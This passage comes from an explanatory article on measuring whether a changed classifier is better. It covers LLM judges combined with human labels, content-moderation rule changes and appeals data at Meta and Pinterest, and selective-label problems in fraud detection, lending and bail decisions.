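H is the share of the reviewed sample that people label as corrections. M_reviewed is the share of the same sample that the model labels as corrections, and M_all is the share of all flips that it labels as corrections. λ sets how much the model's labels count.

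Suppose the model labels 1,200 of the 2,000 flips as corrections, or 60%. People review 200 random flips and find 98 corrections (49%), while the model labels 118 of the same 200 as corrections (59%). The model's share is one point lower in the sample than in the whole group, so the sample seems to contain slightly too few corrections. With λ = 1, the team adds that point and raises its estimate from 49% to 50%. The model overstates the share by about 10 points in both the sample and the whole group, so the bias cancels when the team subtracts one share from the other.

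The value of the model's labels depends on how closely they follow the human ones. Suppose that half of all the flips are corrections, and that the model recognises 90% of the corrections and 70% of the new errors. The margins at 95% confidence are then:

| Method | Margin on the share of corrections |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.6 points |
| With model labels, λ = 1 | ±5.7 points |
| With model labels, λ = 0.63 (the best value) | ±5.2 points |

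The estimate in the last row is about as precise as one from 300 human labels alone. Choosing λ well matters more when the model is poor. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, so a team that chooses the best λ can't do worse than that, apart from the error in estimating λ.

The model's error rates may differ between new blocks and releases, so the team should correct each direction separately. Suppose a model recognises 95% of violations but only 70% of harmless cases. If 40% of the new blocks and 80% of the releases are truly corrections, the model would estimate those shares at 56% and 57%. Subtracting 16 points from both estimates would fix the first but make the second much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same choice in comparisons of two models, where calibrating the judge on one model and applying the result to both takes fewer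 labels than calibrating it on each.

The team can also send people the cases on which the model is unsure. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, do this and rely on the model's predictions elsewhere. Every case contributes its machine label, and each reviewed case adds a correction:

(human label − machine label) / chance of selection

If the model labels a flip a new error (0), a reviewer labels it a correction (1), and the chance of review was 0.2, the case adds 5 to the total. The confidence intervals are valid even if the model is wrong, but they are narrow only if its uncertainty scores show where it is likely to be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that poor uncertainty scores can make the intervals wide and proposes a safer version of the method. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via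 OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning from the data how strongly the chance of review should depend on the model's uncertainty.

### How much human labelling the model saves

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on the saving. If r is the correlation between human and machine labels, the machine labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

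1 / (1 − r²)

In the example above, r² is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6, however many machine labels are added. The result applies to every unbiased method that draws its human labels at random and uses only the two sets of yes-or-no labels.

Their best-known result follows from this formula. When a language model judges a newer model and is no more accurate than the model it judges, r² can't exceed 0.5, so the saving is at most a factor of two. In their tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two and was often much smaller, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

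The factor-of-two limit applies to flips under a different condition, because the quantity to estimate is now the share of flips that are corrections. The limit holds if the judge is no more accurate on the flips than someone who labels them all as corrections or all as new errors, whichever is more common. When the flips are evenly split, any judge that is right more than half the time falls outside this condition, although it may still save less than half the labels. Almost every judge meets the condition on unchanged decisions, because perhaps 99% of those are right.

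This table gives the largest possible multiplier, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions:

| Judge's accuracy | Flips, 50% corrections | Releases, 80% corrections | Unchanged decisions, 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.17 |

The last column shows why high agreement between the judge and people can be misleading. A judge that approved every unchanged decision would agree with people 99% of the time without reducing the number of labels people have to provide.

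The first two columns are probably optimistic, because flips tend to be borderline cases and the judge may make the same kinds of mistakes as one of the configurations. In the earlier example of a third model that mistook 1,000 newly caught scams for ordinary messages, r² is only 0.11. With human labels on a random sample, the team would no longer conclude that the change had made the filter worse, but 200 human labels combined with the machine labels would be only as informative as at most 225 human labels alone.

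Recent measurements also suggest modest savings. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers. If the choices were evenly split and the errors balanced, that would give a multiplier of at most 1.16. The paper's method therefore uses a classifier to predict where the model will agree with people, and uses the model's labels only there. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, at which each human label counts as about 1.5 labels. For yes-or-no labels, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 between the judge and people.

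Dorner and colleagues describe several ways the saving could exceed a factor of two. Judging may be easier than the original task, for example if the judge can see what happened after the decision or has more time than a live filter. A judge that reports probabilities instead of yes or no also helps somewhat. Stratified sampling may help, but in their tests of newer models it rarely took the saving beyond a factor of two.

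Whatever the saving, the team has to keep collecting human labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that reliable rankings of models require continued human sampling unless the judge reproduces human preferences perfectly. A filter's next policy change will flip a different set of decisions, and the same judge may make different mistakes on them, so the team can't assume that the bias it measured last time still applies.

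## Content moderation: reviewers, appeals and rules that change

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each case has one right decision and that trusted reviewers can find it. Both assumptions are less reliable in content moderation, because platforms rewrite their rules, which changes the right decision in some cases, and reviewers often disagree about how to apply the rules. Platforms also learn about many of their mistakes from users' complaints, which rarely concern violations that a filter missed.

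### When the rule itself changes

Suppose a platform bans adverts for a weight-loss drug that it used to allow. The old configuration was right to allow such an advert at the time, and the new one is right to block it now. Reviewers can't call the flip a correction or a new error until they know which rule to apply. For a new block, there are four possibilities:

| Right decision under the old rule | Right decision under the new rule | What the new block means |
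|---|---|---|
| block | block | the new configuration fixes an old mistake |
| allow | block | the filter follows the change of rule |
| allow | allow | the new configuration makes a new mistake |
| block | allow | the filter moves against the change of rule |

In the 100,000-case log, the panel found 1,000 corrections and 1,000 new errors. Suppose it was applying the old rule, and that the new rule bans another 1,000 cases in the log. The old configuration allowed all of these. The new one blocks 700 of them, which the panel had counted as new errors, and still allows the other 300. The same flips now support three different results:

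| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both configurations judged by the old rule | 0 |
| Both configurations judged by the new rule | +1.4 points |
| Old configuration judged by the old rule, new one by the new rule | +0.4 points |

A platform makes the last of these comparisons when it publishes a quarterly error rate measured under the rule in force at the time. The new rule turned 1,000 of the old configuration's correct decisions into mistakes, so this comparison hides most of the gain.

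Once the platform has adopted the new rule, the relevant figure is the gain of 1.4 points, which combines two effects. Half of the gain comes from the 700 newly banned cases that the filter now blocks. The other half comes from cases that both rules treat alike, where the filter made 1,000 corrections and 300 new errors. Only the second half is evidence that the filter has become better at applying unchanged rules. If the team is replacing the model as well as the rule, it can first replay the new model with the old rule to measure the model's contribution.

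A rule change can also make past decisions wrong. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it wasn't enforcing policies that no longer existed. A ban under a dropped policy may have been right when Meta imposed it, so lifting it doesn't necessarily correct a reviewer's mistake.

Filters don't always follow a new rule, so it can be a bad sign if few decisions change after a rule change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images and 28 policies. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in an educational picture, while a family policy would block it. For 262 of the images, the right decision was to allow the image under some policies and block it under others. GPT-5.4 was right in 68% of the tests but scored 45.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit only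 for handling these same-image changes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 57% of the tests and scored 18.8 on that measure. Newer models may do better.

Song and colleagues' labeling method could also help a team that changes its rules often. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and a program then applied each policy to those facts. A team with such records could relabel old cases under a new rule without reviewing them again, as long as the rule depended only on facts already recorded.

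### Pinterest's two sets of labels

When Pinterest changes a rule, its specialists label the same items twice. Tian and colleagues describe the process, which starts with the company's expert-labelled reference set. Each version of the set is permanent, and every label belongs to a particular version of the policy.

To extend the set, Pinterest draws candidates from user reports and from the samples it uses to measure how common violations are. A model uses a numerical description of each image's content to estimate how likely the image is to be in the set already. Specialists get the low-scoring images first, so they spend their time on material the set lacks. Pinterest also sorts images into 256 groups by content and tracks how many of the groups the set covers. The set deliberately overrepresents rare and borderline items, so error rates measured on it don't apply to ordinary traffic unless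 the team adjusts for each item's chance of selection.

When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing set under the new guidelines. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many items change from harmless to violating and how many change the other way. Pinterest can do this before it changes any prompt or retrains any reviewer, so the comparison measures only the effect of the rule change.

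Pinterest then scores every labeller, human or machine, against the new labels only. This can miss a labeller that has become worse at the rules that stayed the same. Tian and colleagues consider the check sufficient because they expect such a labeller's overall score to fall, but gains on the changed rules can offset the loss. Suppose the new policy changes the labels of 100 items out of 1,000. If a new prompt gets 80 more of those right and 50 fewer of the other 900, its overall score rises by 30 items. A team with both sets of labels can detect the loss by scoring the changed and unchanged items separately.

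The published results are for adult content and use a single non-expert reviewer as the baseline. Recall is the share of violations that a labeller catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. All figures are differences in percentage points:

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.6 |
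| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5, prompt for few false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 | −5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 | −6.9 |

Gemini caught many more violations than the single reviewer but flagged far more harmless items. Pinterest didn't publish the baseline, but the differences in recall, precision and accuracy are consistent with only a narrow range of values. They imply that about 58% of the items were violations, and that the single reviewer caught about 75% of them and wrongly flagged about one harmless item in eight, while Gemini caught roughly 97% of violations and flagged about 60% of harmless items.

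The trade-off looks much worse when violations are rare. If 100 items out of 100,000 were violations and the same rates applied, Gemini would catch about 22 more violations than the reviewer and wrongly flag about 47,700 more harmless items. The actual number of wrong flags would probably be far lower, because most harmless content is easier to recognise than the items in the reference set. Tian and colleagues add that Pinterest's live systems combine several labellers.

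Pinterest also uses the set to find out why a model's score has changed. It reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. If the score differs, that suggests a technical fault or random variation. It separately tests the model on newly added items, and a lower score on those suggests that the content on the platform has changed.

### More detailed rules, mostly the same decisions

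A platform can also explain a rule more fully without changing it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content*, the September 2026 study of Bluesky posts mentioned earlier, the shortest prompt only defined the labels. Longer prompts added either the reasons behind the policy, or detailed rules and exceptions, or both. Between 95% and 96% of predictions stayed the same when the level of detail changed.

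But on randomly drawn posts, models flagged about half as many posts under the detailed rules. Both results are possible because models flagged few posts even under the short prompt. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under the short prompt and only 40 of those 80 under the long one, its decision stays the same on 96% of the 1,000 posts.

The 96% doesn't show whether the 40 releases were right. Human annotators judged 2.7% of the random posts to be violations, or about 27 in 1,000. Suppose the model's original 80 flags included 20 of these:

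| The 40 posts it stops flagging | Decisions unchanged | Violations still caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 harmless posts | 96% | 20 | rises from 25% to 50% |
| 20 violations and 20 harmless posts | 96% | 0 | falls from 25% to 0 |

Measured against the human labels, the actual change was an improvement. With the detailed rules, models' F1 scores on random posts rose by up to 25%. Even with the full policy, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.5, missed about a third of the violations among the random posts, though that estimate is imprecise because there were few violations.

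### Reviewers who make mistakes

The Bluesky study also shows that flips can be hard to judge. When two of its authors labelled the whole collection of posts, they agreed closely (kappa 0.81). They later examined posts on which gemma4 and qwen3.5 had disagreed, and chose whether one model's decision was better, both were acceptable or neither was. Kappa for these choices was only 0.27. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other had labelled it safe, the annotators preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. Having four options may explain part of the drop, but a team that labels flips will face many such cases.

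Reviewers' mistakes usually make a real improvement look smaller. If reviewers miss a share m of violations and wrongly flag a share f of harmless cases, then for new blocks:

labelled share of corrections = true share × (1 − m) + (1 − true share) × f

For releases, m and f swap places, because a release is a correction when the case is harmless. Take the flips in the log under the new rule, and suppose each reviewer is about as accurate as Pinterest's single reviewer, with m = 25% and f = 12.5%:

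| | Flips | True corrections | Labelled as corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New blocks** | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,300 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.125 = 1,000 |
| **Releases** | 500 | 400 | 400 × 0.875 + 100 × 0.25 = 375 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,375 |

The true gain is 1.4 points, but the team would measure (1,375 − 625) / 100,000 = 0.75 points. If it knows the reviewers' error rates, it can reverse the calculation. For new blocks:

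true share = (labelled share − f) / (1 − m − f) = (66.7% − 12.5%) / 62.5% = 86.7%

That recovers the 1,300 corrections, but dividing by 0.625 also makes the margin of error 1.6 times as wide. The error rates have to be measured on cases like the flipped ones. Reviewers probably make more mistakes on borderline cases than on an ordinary test set, in which case using error rates from the test set would leave the adjusted figure too low.

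At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers caught 4.0 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and its false positive rate was 2.8 points lower. If the reviewers' errors were independent, these improvements would have been about 9 and 8 points. The smaller actual improvements suggest that the reviewers often made mistakes on the same items.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of reviews needed for the samples that the company uses to measure its own mistakes. Two people may review an item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. This gives the same result as a three-person vote.

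Reviewers who know which configuration made each decision can make a change look like an improvement when it isn't one. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 flips are corrections and 1,000 are new errors. If reviewers side with the new configuration on a random tenth of the flips, whichever decision was right, and label the rest correctly, they would record 1,100 corrections and 900 new errors. The apparent gain would be 0.2 points, with a z of 4.5 in McNemar's test. Labelling more flips would increase z without removing the bias.

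To prevent this, the team can show reviewers the case and the current rule without either configuration's decision. It should also mix in some cases whose decision did not change, because reviewers who know that a queue contains only new blocks can tell what the new configuration decided in every case.

Some cases have no clear answer under the rule as written, and forcing reviewers to choose hides this. If reviewers judge 1,100 flips to be corrections, 700 to be new errors and 200 to be unclear, the gain is between 0.2 and 0.6 points, depending on how the unclear cases count. If the range included zero, the team might do better to clarify the rule than to collect more labels. Pinterest treats low agreement among its labellers as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed, and reviews both.

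### Appeals and restored posts

When a user appeals a removal, someone at the platform looks at the post again, and the platform restores it or upholds the decision. These outcomes can be used as labels, but only for decisions that somebody disputed. A team that treats restored posts as mistakes and everything else as correct will therefore get a distorted estimate of how often it is wrong.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures on complaints. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers posts in the EU from January to June 2025:

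| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that led to restoration | Posts restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3 |

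The ratios are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals, but the rows for cybersecurity and hateful conduct still show how misleading the success rate of appeals can be. Meta restored the same share of removed posts in both categories, but 94% of complaints succeeded for cybersecurity and 12% for hateful conduct. The success rates differed because users complained about hateful-conduct removals eight times as often.

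Many people don't appeal mistaken removals. They may not notice the removal, or may not think the post is worth the trouble. Meta estimated from samples labelled by reviewers that about one in ten of its removals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake. The table shows that it restored about one in thirty of the posts it removed in the EU earlier that year. The periods and regions differ, but the gap suggests that most posts removed by mistake are never restored.

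Missed violations are even less likely to appear in appeals, because people who post harmful content don't complain when the filter allows it. Someone else has to see the post, report it, learn that the platform left it up and then ask for another review. Facebook received 1.94 million complaints of this kind about ordinary posts in the EU in the same six months, and removed 190,252 items as a result. A scam that its victims haven't noticed, or a post in a group whose members all approve of it, may never be reported.

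This makes appeals a poor way to compare two configurations. Suppose the new configuration wrongly blocks 900 harmless posts and a fifth of those users appeal and win, so the platform restores 180 posts. The 100 violations that the new configuration releases will probably produce few complaints, and the 600 violations it newly catches will produce only failed appeals, if any. A looser filter will nearly always look better by this measure, since even removing half of a filter's blocks at random would cut appeals by about half.

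Outside bodies also hear disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists potentially violating content that a platform has left up among the disputes the centre accepted in the year to March 2026. The centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and Euronews (2026) reported that it overturned 70% of them. These cases show that platforms miss some violations of their own rules, but 70% isn't the share of all such decisions that are wrong, because these users cared enough and were confident enough to take the dispute to an outside body.

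According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, while outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The difference may be due partly to who judges the dispute and partly to which disputes reach an outside body.

Appeals are more useful as a warning that a system may be making errors. Before Meta fully launches a new automated system, it runs the system in shadow mode and has people check the decisions. After launch, it monitors the number of removals and appeals, and how often appeals succeed. If these figures look abnormal, Meta may send a sample of the system's recent decisions to reviewers.

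### The error rates that platforms publish

Since 2025, Meta has published several measures of error that don't always change in the same direction. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that 10% to 20% of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Meta then turned off some inaccurate automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

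A fall in the number of mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that decisions have become more accurate. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company estimates the number of wrongful removals. For each type of violation, the calculation is:

wrongful removals = removals × (1 − precision)

*Precision* is the share of removals that were right. If precision stays at 85% and removals fall from 1 million to 500,000, wrongful removals fall from 150,000 to 75,000, even though each removal is as likely to be wrong as before.

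Meta makes the calculation separately for each type of violation because spam dominates the totals. Suppose a platform removes 100 million spam posts with 99% precision and 5 million violent posts with 80% precision. Its overall precision is about 98%, even though one in five of its removals for violence is wrong.

Meta began publishing precision for its removals worldwide in late 2025. In the third quarter, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. At the end of June 2026, Meta put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision doesn't account for missed violations, which Meta measures through *prevalence*, the share of content views that go to violating content. In early 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its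 own efforts to make fewer mistakes. Prevalence rose again in the next quarter, which Meta attributed to changes it had made to reduce mistakes. Meta's effort to reduce wrongful removals therefore seems to have let more violent content through.

Prevalence can also change because reviewers label the samples differently, as the Instagram figures discussed earlier showed. A platform can separate this from a real change by having reviewers relabel an old sample under the new instructions, much as Pinterest does when it changes a policy.

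The DSA requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Meta's report for the first half of 2025 used the *automation overturn rate*, the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. Meta calls this only an approximate guide, because some restored posts had been correctly removed and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

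The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so it was above 4.1% in every language. The two sets of figures cover different content, but a reader who saw only the 4.1% would get a much more favourable impression. The differences between languages do not show where the filter is least accurate, because speakers of some languages may appeal more often than others.

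Since July 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use a standard template with separate entries for the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system. It also requires them to describe any substantive change in how they calculate or define their figures, which should help readers tell a change in performance from a change in measurement. The first reports in this format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

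Recall will be the hardest of these figures to get right. The template requires it for automatically removed content, but no one can count the violations a system missed by looking only at what it removed.

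## Outcomes hidden by the decision: fraud, credit and bail

A fraud team can rarely check whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, whereas a moderator can look again at a post that a filter removed. The team usually learns of fraud when a cardholder disputes a charge, and a blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Lenders have the same difficulty finding out whether applicants they turned down would have repaid.

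### Which flips have outcomes

Suppose the 100,000-case log contains card payments. The old configuration was the one in force, so its decisions determine which payments have an outcome:

| | New configuration allows | New configuration blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Old configuration allowed** | 96,500, outcomes known | 1,500 new blocks, outcomes known |
| **Old configuration blocked** | 500 releases, no outcomes | 1,500, no outcomes |

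If cardholders disputed 600 of the 1,500 newly blocked payments, the team knows without reviewing them that the new blocks contain 600 corrections and 900 new errors, a net loss of 300 right decisions. The team doesn't know how many of the 500 newly released payments are honest. Overall accuracy could rise by 0.2 percentage points if they all are, or fall by 0.8 points if they are all fraud. The new configuration is as accurate as the old one only if 400 of the 500 are honest.

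Leaving the releases out makes the comparison unfair. The old configuration allowed every payment that has an outcome, so on those payments it caught no fraud and turned away no honest customers. Any configuration that blocks some of them will look better at catching fraud and worse at letting honest customers through. If a change only loosened the filter, every changed decision would be a release, and the log would have no outcomes for them.

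Once the new configuration goes live, the team starts to see what happens to the newly released payments, but it can learn about the 900 honest payments now being blocked only from complaints.

The missing outcomes also affect later models. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat (2018) gives the example of a team that retrains its model after a year of using it to block payments. The team uses the same method and the same amount of data, but the new model does much worse in testing. Manapat doesn't think criminals' changing tactics can explain such a large drop. The first model had been blocking the payments it recognised as fraud, so the team could train and test the second only on the payments the first had allowed.

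### Waiting for disputes

Outcomes also arrive late. A cardholder may take a week or two months to notice a fraudulent charge, so Manapat leaves a gap of about 60 days between the latest payments used and the model's launch. For a model that goes live at the end of December, the team trains on payments up to September and tests on payments from October.

A team that doesn't wait for disputes to come in will undercount fraud. If it replayed recent payments with only 60% of the eventual disputes in, it would find 360 frauds among the 1,500 new blocks and count the other 240 as honest payments. The new blocks would then appear to reduce the number of right decisions by 780 instead of 300. The delay makes any stricter configuration look worse than it is.

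The team can instead use older payments to estimate what share of disputes arrives within a given time, then divide the number received so far by that share (360 / 0.6 = 600). This works if cardholders still dispute charges at the same pace. Lenders have a harder choice, since their applicants may have changed by the time a loan defaults.

### Applicants whom only one model accepts

When a lender replaces its credit model, the flips are the applicants whom only one of the two models accepts. Suppose each model accepts 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and they agree on 5,600 of those:

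| | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Both models accept** | 5,600 | known, and the same for both |
| **Only the old model accepts** | 400 | 48 (12%) |
| **Only the new model accepts** | 400 | unknown |

The new model reduces bad loans only if fewer than 12% of the 400 applicants in the last row would default. If its scores put their risk at 6%, the lender might expect 24 fewer defaults. But the model learned to score applicants from data on people who got loans, and there are two reasons to doubt that its scores apply to people who didn't.

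Loan officers may have used information that isn't in the data. Perhaps they turned down applicants who looked sound on paper but couldn't explain a gap in their income. Accepted applicants with similar records could explain theirs, so they probably repaid more reliably than the rejected ones would have. If the rejected applicants' true default rate were 15%, the new model would add 12 defaults instead of avoiding 24.

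An automatic cut-off avoids this problem because the lender has a record of everything that went into the decision. But if the old model rejected everyone below a certain score, no accepted applicant resembles the rejected ones, and the lender has to extrapolate.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates by using two assumptions that statisticians call *missing at random* and *overlap*. The first means that, among applicants with the same recorded details, the decision had nothing to do with whether they would repay. The second means that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. When the decision-maker saw information that isn't in the data, the paper gives only a range of possible values.

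The assumptions are also hard to defend in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers models that predict neurological recovery, where some patients' outcomes are never observed. Whether an outcome is observed can depend on the prognosis the model is supposed to help with, and on things doctors noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

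Lenders use *reject inference* to estimate the missing repayment outcomes. One simple version assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid like accepted applicants with the same score, which is the missing-at-random assumption again. Another uses rejected applicants' repayment records on loans from other lenders, but those loans may have had different terms, and some applicants will not have received one.

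A third approach uses agreement among decision-makers to fill in missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in a bad outcome for cases that several decision-makers would consistently reject, as described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023). This has the same weakness as discrepant analysis in medicine, because a mistake that all the decision-makers share is recorded as fact.

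### Letting some blocked payments through

The most direct way to find out whether the payments a model blocks are fraudulent is to allow a few of them. Manapat's simplest version lets through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked. Each one is then counted as 20 payments, using the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects for unequal chances of review.

In Manapat's illustration, the model scores 100,000 of a million payments above the blocking threshold of 50. The filter lets 5,000 of them through, or one in 20, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraud. Precision is therefore about 80%, and the model has flagged an estimated 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. Manapat chose the numbers for easy arithmetic. Real fraud is far rarer, at about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How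 we built it*.

A uniform 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraud. Manapat prefers a chance that falls as the score rises, with many payments let through just above the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the maximum score. For each payment, the system logs the score, the chance of being allowed, the decision it would ordinarily have made and the one it actually made. Manapat's talk uses four allowed payments to show the calculation:

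| Score | Chance of being allowed | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | honest |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 1/4 | 4 | honest |
| 65 | 1/5 | 5 | fraud |

With the threshold at 50, the blocked weight is 4 + 5 = 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. The total weight of fraud is 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%. Lowering it to 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. Four payments are far too few to rely on, but with enough of them a team could compare any number of configurations on the same data, including looser ones.

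### What the extra outcomes cost

Suppose the team had been letting through 5% of blocked payments while it collected the 100,000-case log. About 25 of the 500 releases would then have known outcomes. If 20 were honest and 5 were fraud, the team would estimate 400 corrections and 100 new errors among all 500. That net gain of 300 would cancel the loss of 300 from the new blocks, leaving accuracy unchanged.

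The margin of error is about ±0.15 percentage points, and all of it comes from those 25 payments. If 22 of them had been legitimate instead of 20, the team would have estimated a gain of 0.08 points.

The price depends on which payments get a chance. Assume again that everything both configurations block is fraud:

| Payments that may go through | Let through | Frauds among them | Margin on the change in accuracy |
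|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all 2,000 that the old configuration blocks | 100 | 80 | ±0.15 points |
| 5% of the 500 that the new one would allow | 25 | 5 | ±0.15 points |
| 20% of the 500 that the new one would allow | 100 | 20 | ±0.07 points |

A team that only wants to compare two configurations should therefore run the new one in shadow and let through only payments the two would decide differently. By letting through 20% of those, it learns more than it would from 5% of everything and accepts a quarter as much fraud. But the data can't be used to judge a third configuration that would allow other payments. Manapat's approach costs more but allows that comparison.

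When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a very small chance of selection, and therefore an enormous weight, entered or left the window. In the million-payment illustration, one honest payment with a weight of 10,000 would cut the estimated precision from 80% to about 73%.

Retries cause a different problem, because a fraudster whose payment fails will often try the same card again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. Ten payments from one fraudster also aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Manapat solves this by randomising whole checkout sessions, so that the filter allows every attempt in a session or none.

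### When a lottery is unacceptable

Letting suspected fraud through is easiest to defend when the loss is small and the organisation running the test pays for it. Manapat imagines a risk team granting a budget of $10,000 a month. But by default the merchant loses the money when a cardholder disputes a charge, so a payment company that deliberately allows suspected fraud should cover the loss.

Random approval is harder to justify in credit. An applicant who gets a loan by lottery and defaults still owes the debt and has a damaged credit record, even if the lender budgeted for its own loss. No court could justify releasing someone by lottery when the judge expects them to hurt a particular person. The same objection applies wherever the harm would be serious and irreversible, or where the law forbids approval.

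A team can block all such cases, but it will then learn nothing about how they would have turned out. If it lets through only payments under $50, it will learn little about fraud on larger ones.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. A defendant whom a strict judge detained might have been released by a lenient one. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in leniency in a method they call *contraction*.

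Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them miss a court date or commit a new crime. The strict judge releases 800, and 150 of them do. To test an algorithm, researchers have it pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. If 45 of those 100 were among the 180 who missed court or committed a new crime, the algorithm would release 800 defendants, as the strict judge did, but with 135 failures instead of 150.

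The method never needs an outcome for a detained defendant, because it only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known. For the same reason, it can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also leaves in jail the 100 people whom that judge detained, though the algorithm might have released some of them. It therefore tests the algorithm's detentions added to that judge's.

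Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to bail records. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an algorithm can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

Chen and colleagues set out what such comparisons assume. Judges must differ in leniency, the assignment must be unrelated to anything hidden about the defendant, and the judge may affect what researchers observe only through the decision to release. Random assignment makes these conditions plausible, but they aren't enough to work out how all defendants would have behaved. An exact answer needs a further condition: among people with the same recorded details, the gap between strict and lenient judges can't be related to hidden risk. With two judges, the estimate is then:

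failure rate if everyone were released = difference in failures / difference in releases = (180 − 150) / (900 − 800) = 30%

This can't be right, because it implies 300 failures among the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants. Only 180 of the 900 released defendants failed, so there would have to be 120 failures among the 100 detained. The further condition must therefore be false here, as we would expect if judges disagree mostly about risky defendants. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong in general.

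Without it, the data still put bounds on the rate. The rate is 18% if none of the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants would have failed, and 28% if all of them would have. The strict judge's records give a wider range, 15% to 35%, so they don't narrow these bounds.

A team with a fully automated filter can sometimes use an earlier threshold in place of a lenient judge. If the filter blocked payments at a score of 0.95 last spring and blocks them at 0.90 now, the team has outcomes for last spring's payments that scored between the two. It has to assume that such payments are as likely to be fraudulent now as they were then.

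### An experiment with judges

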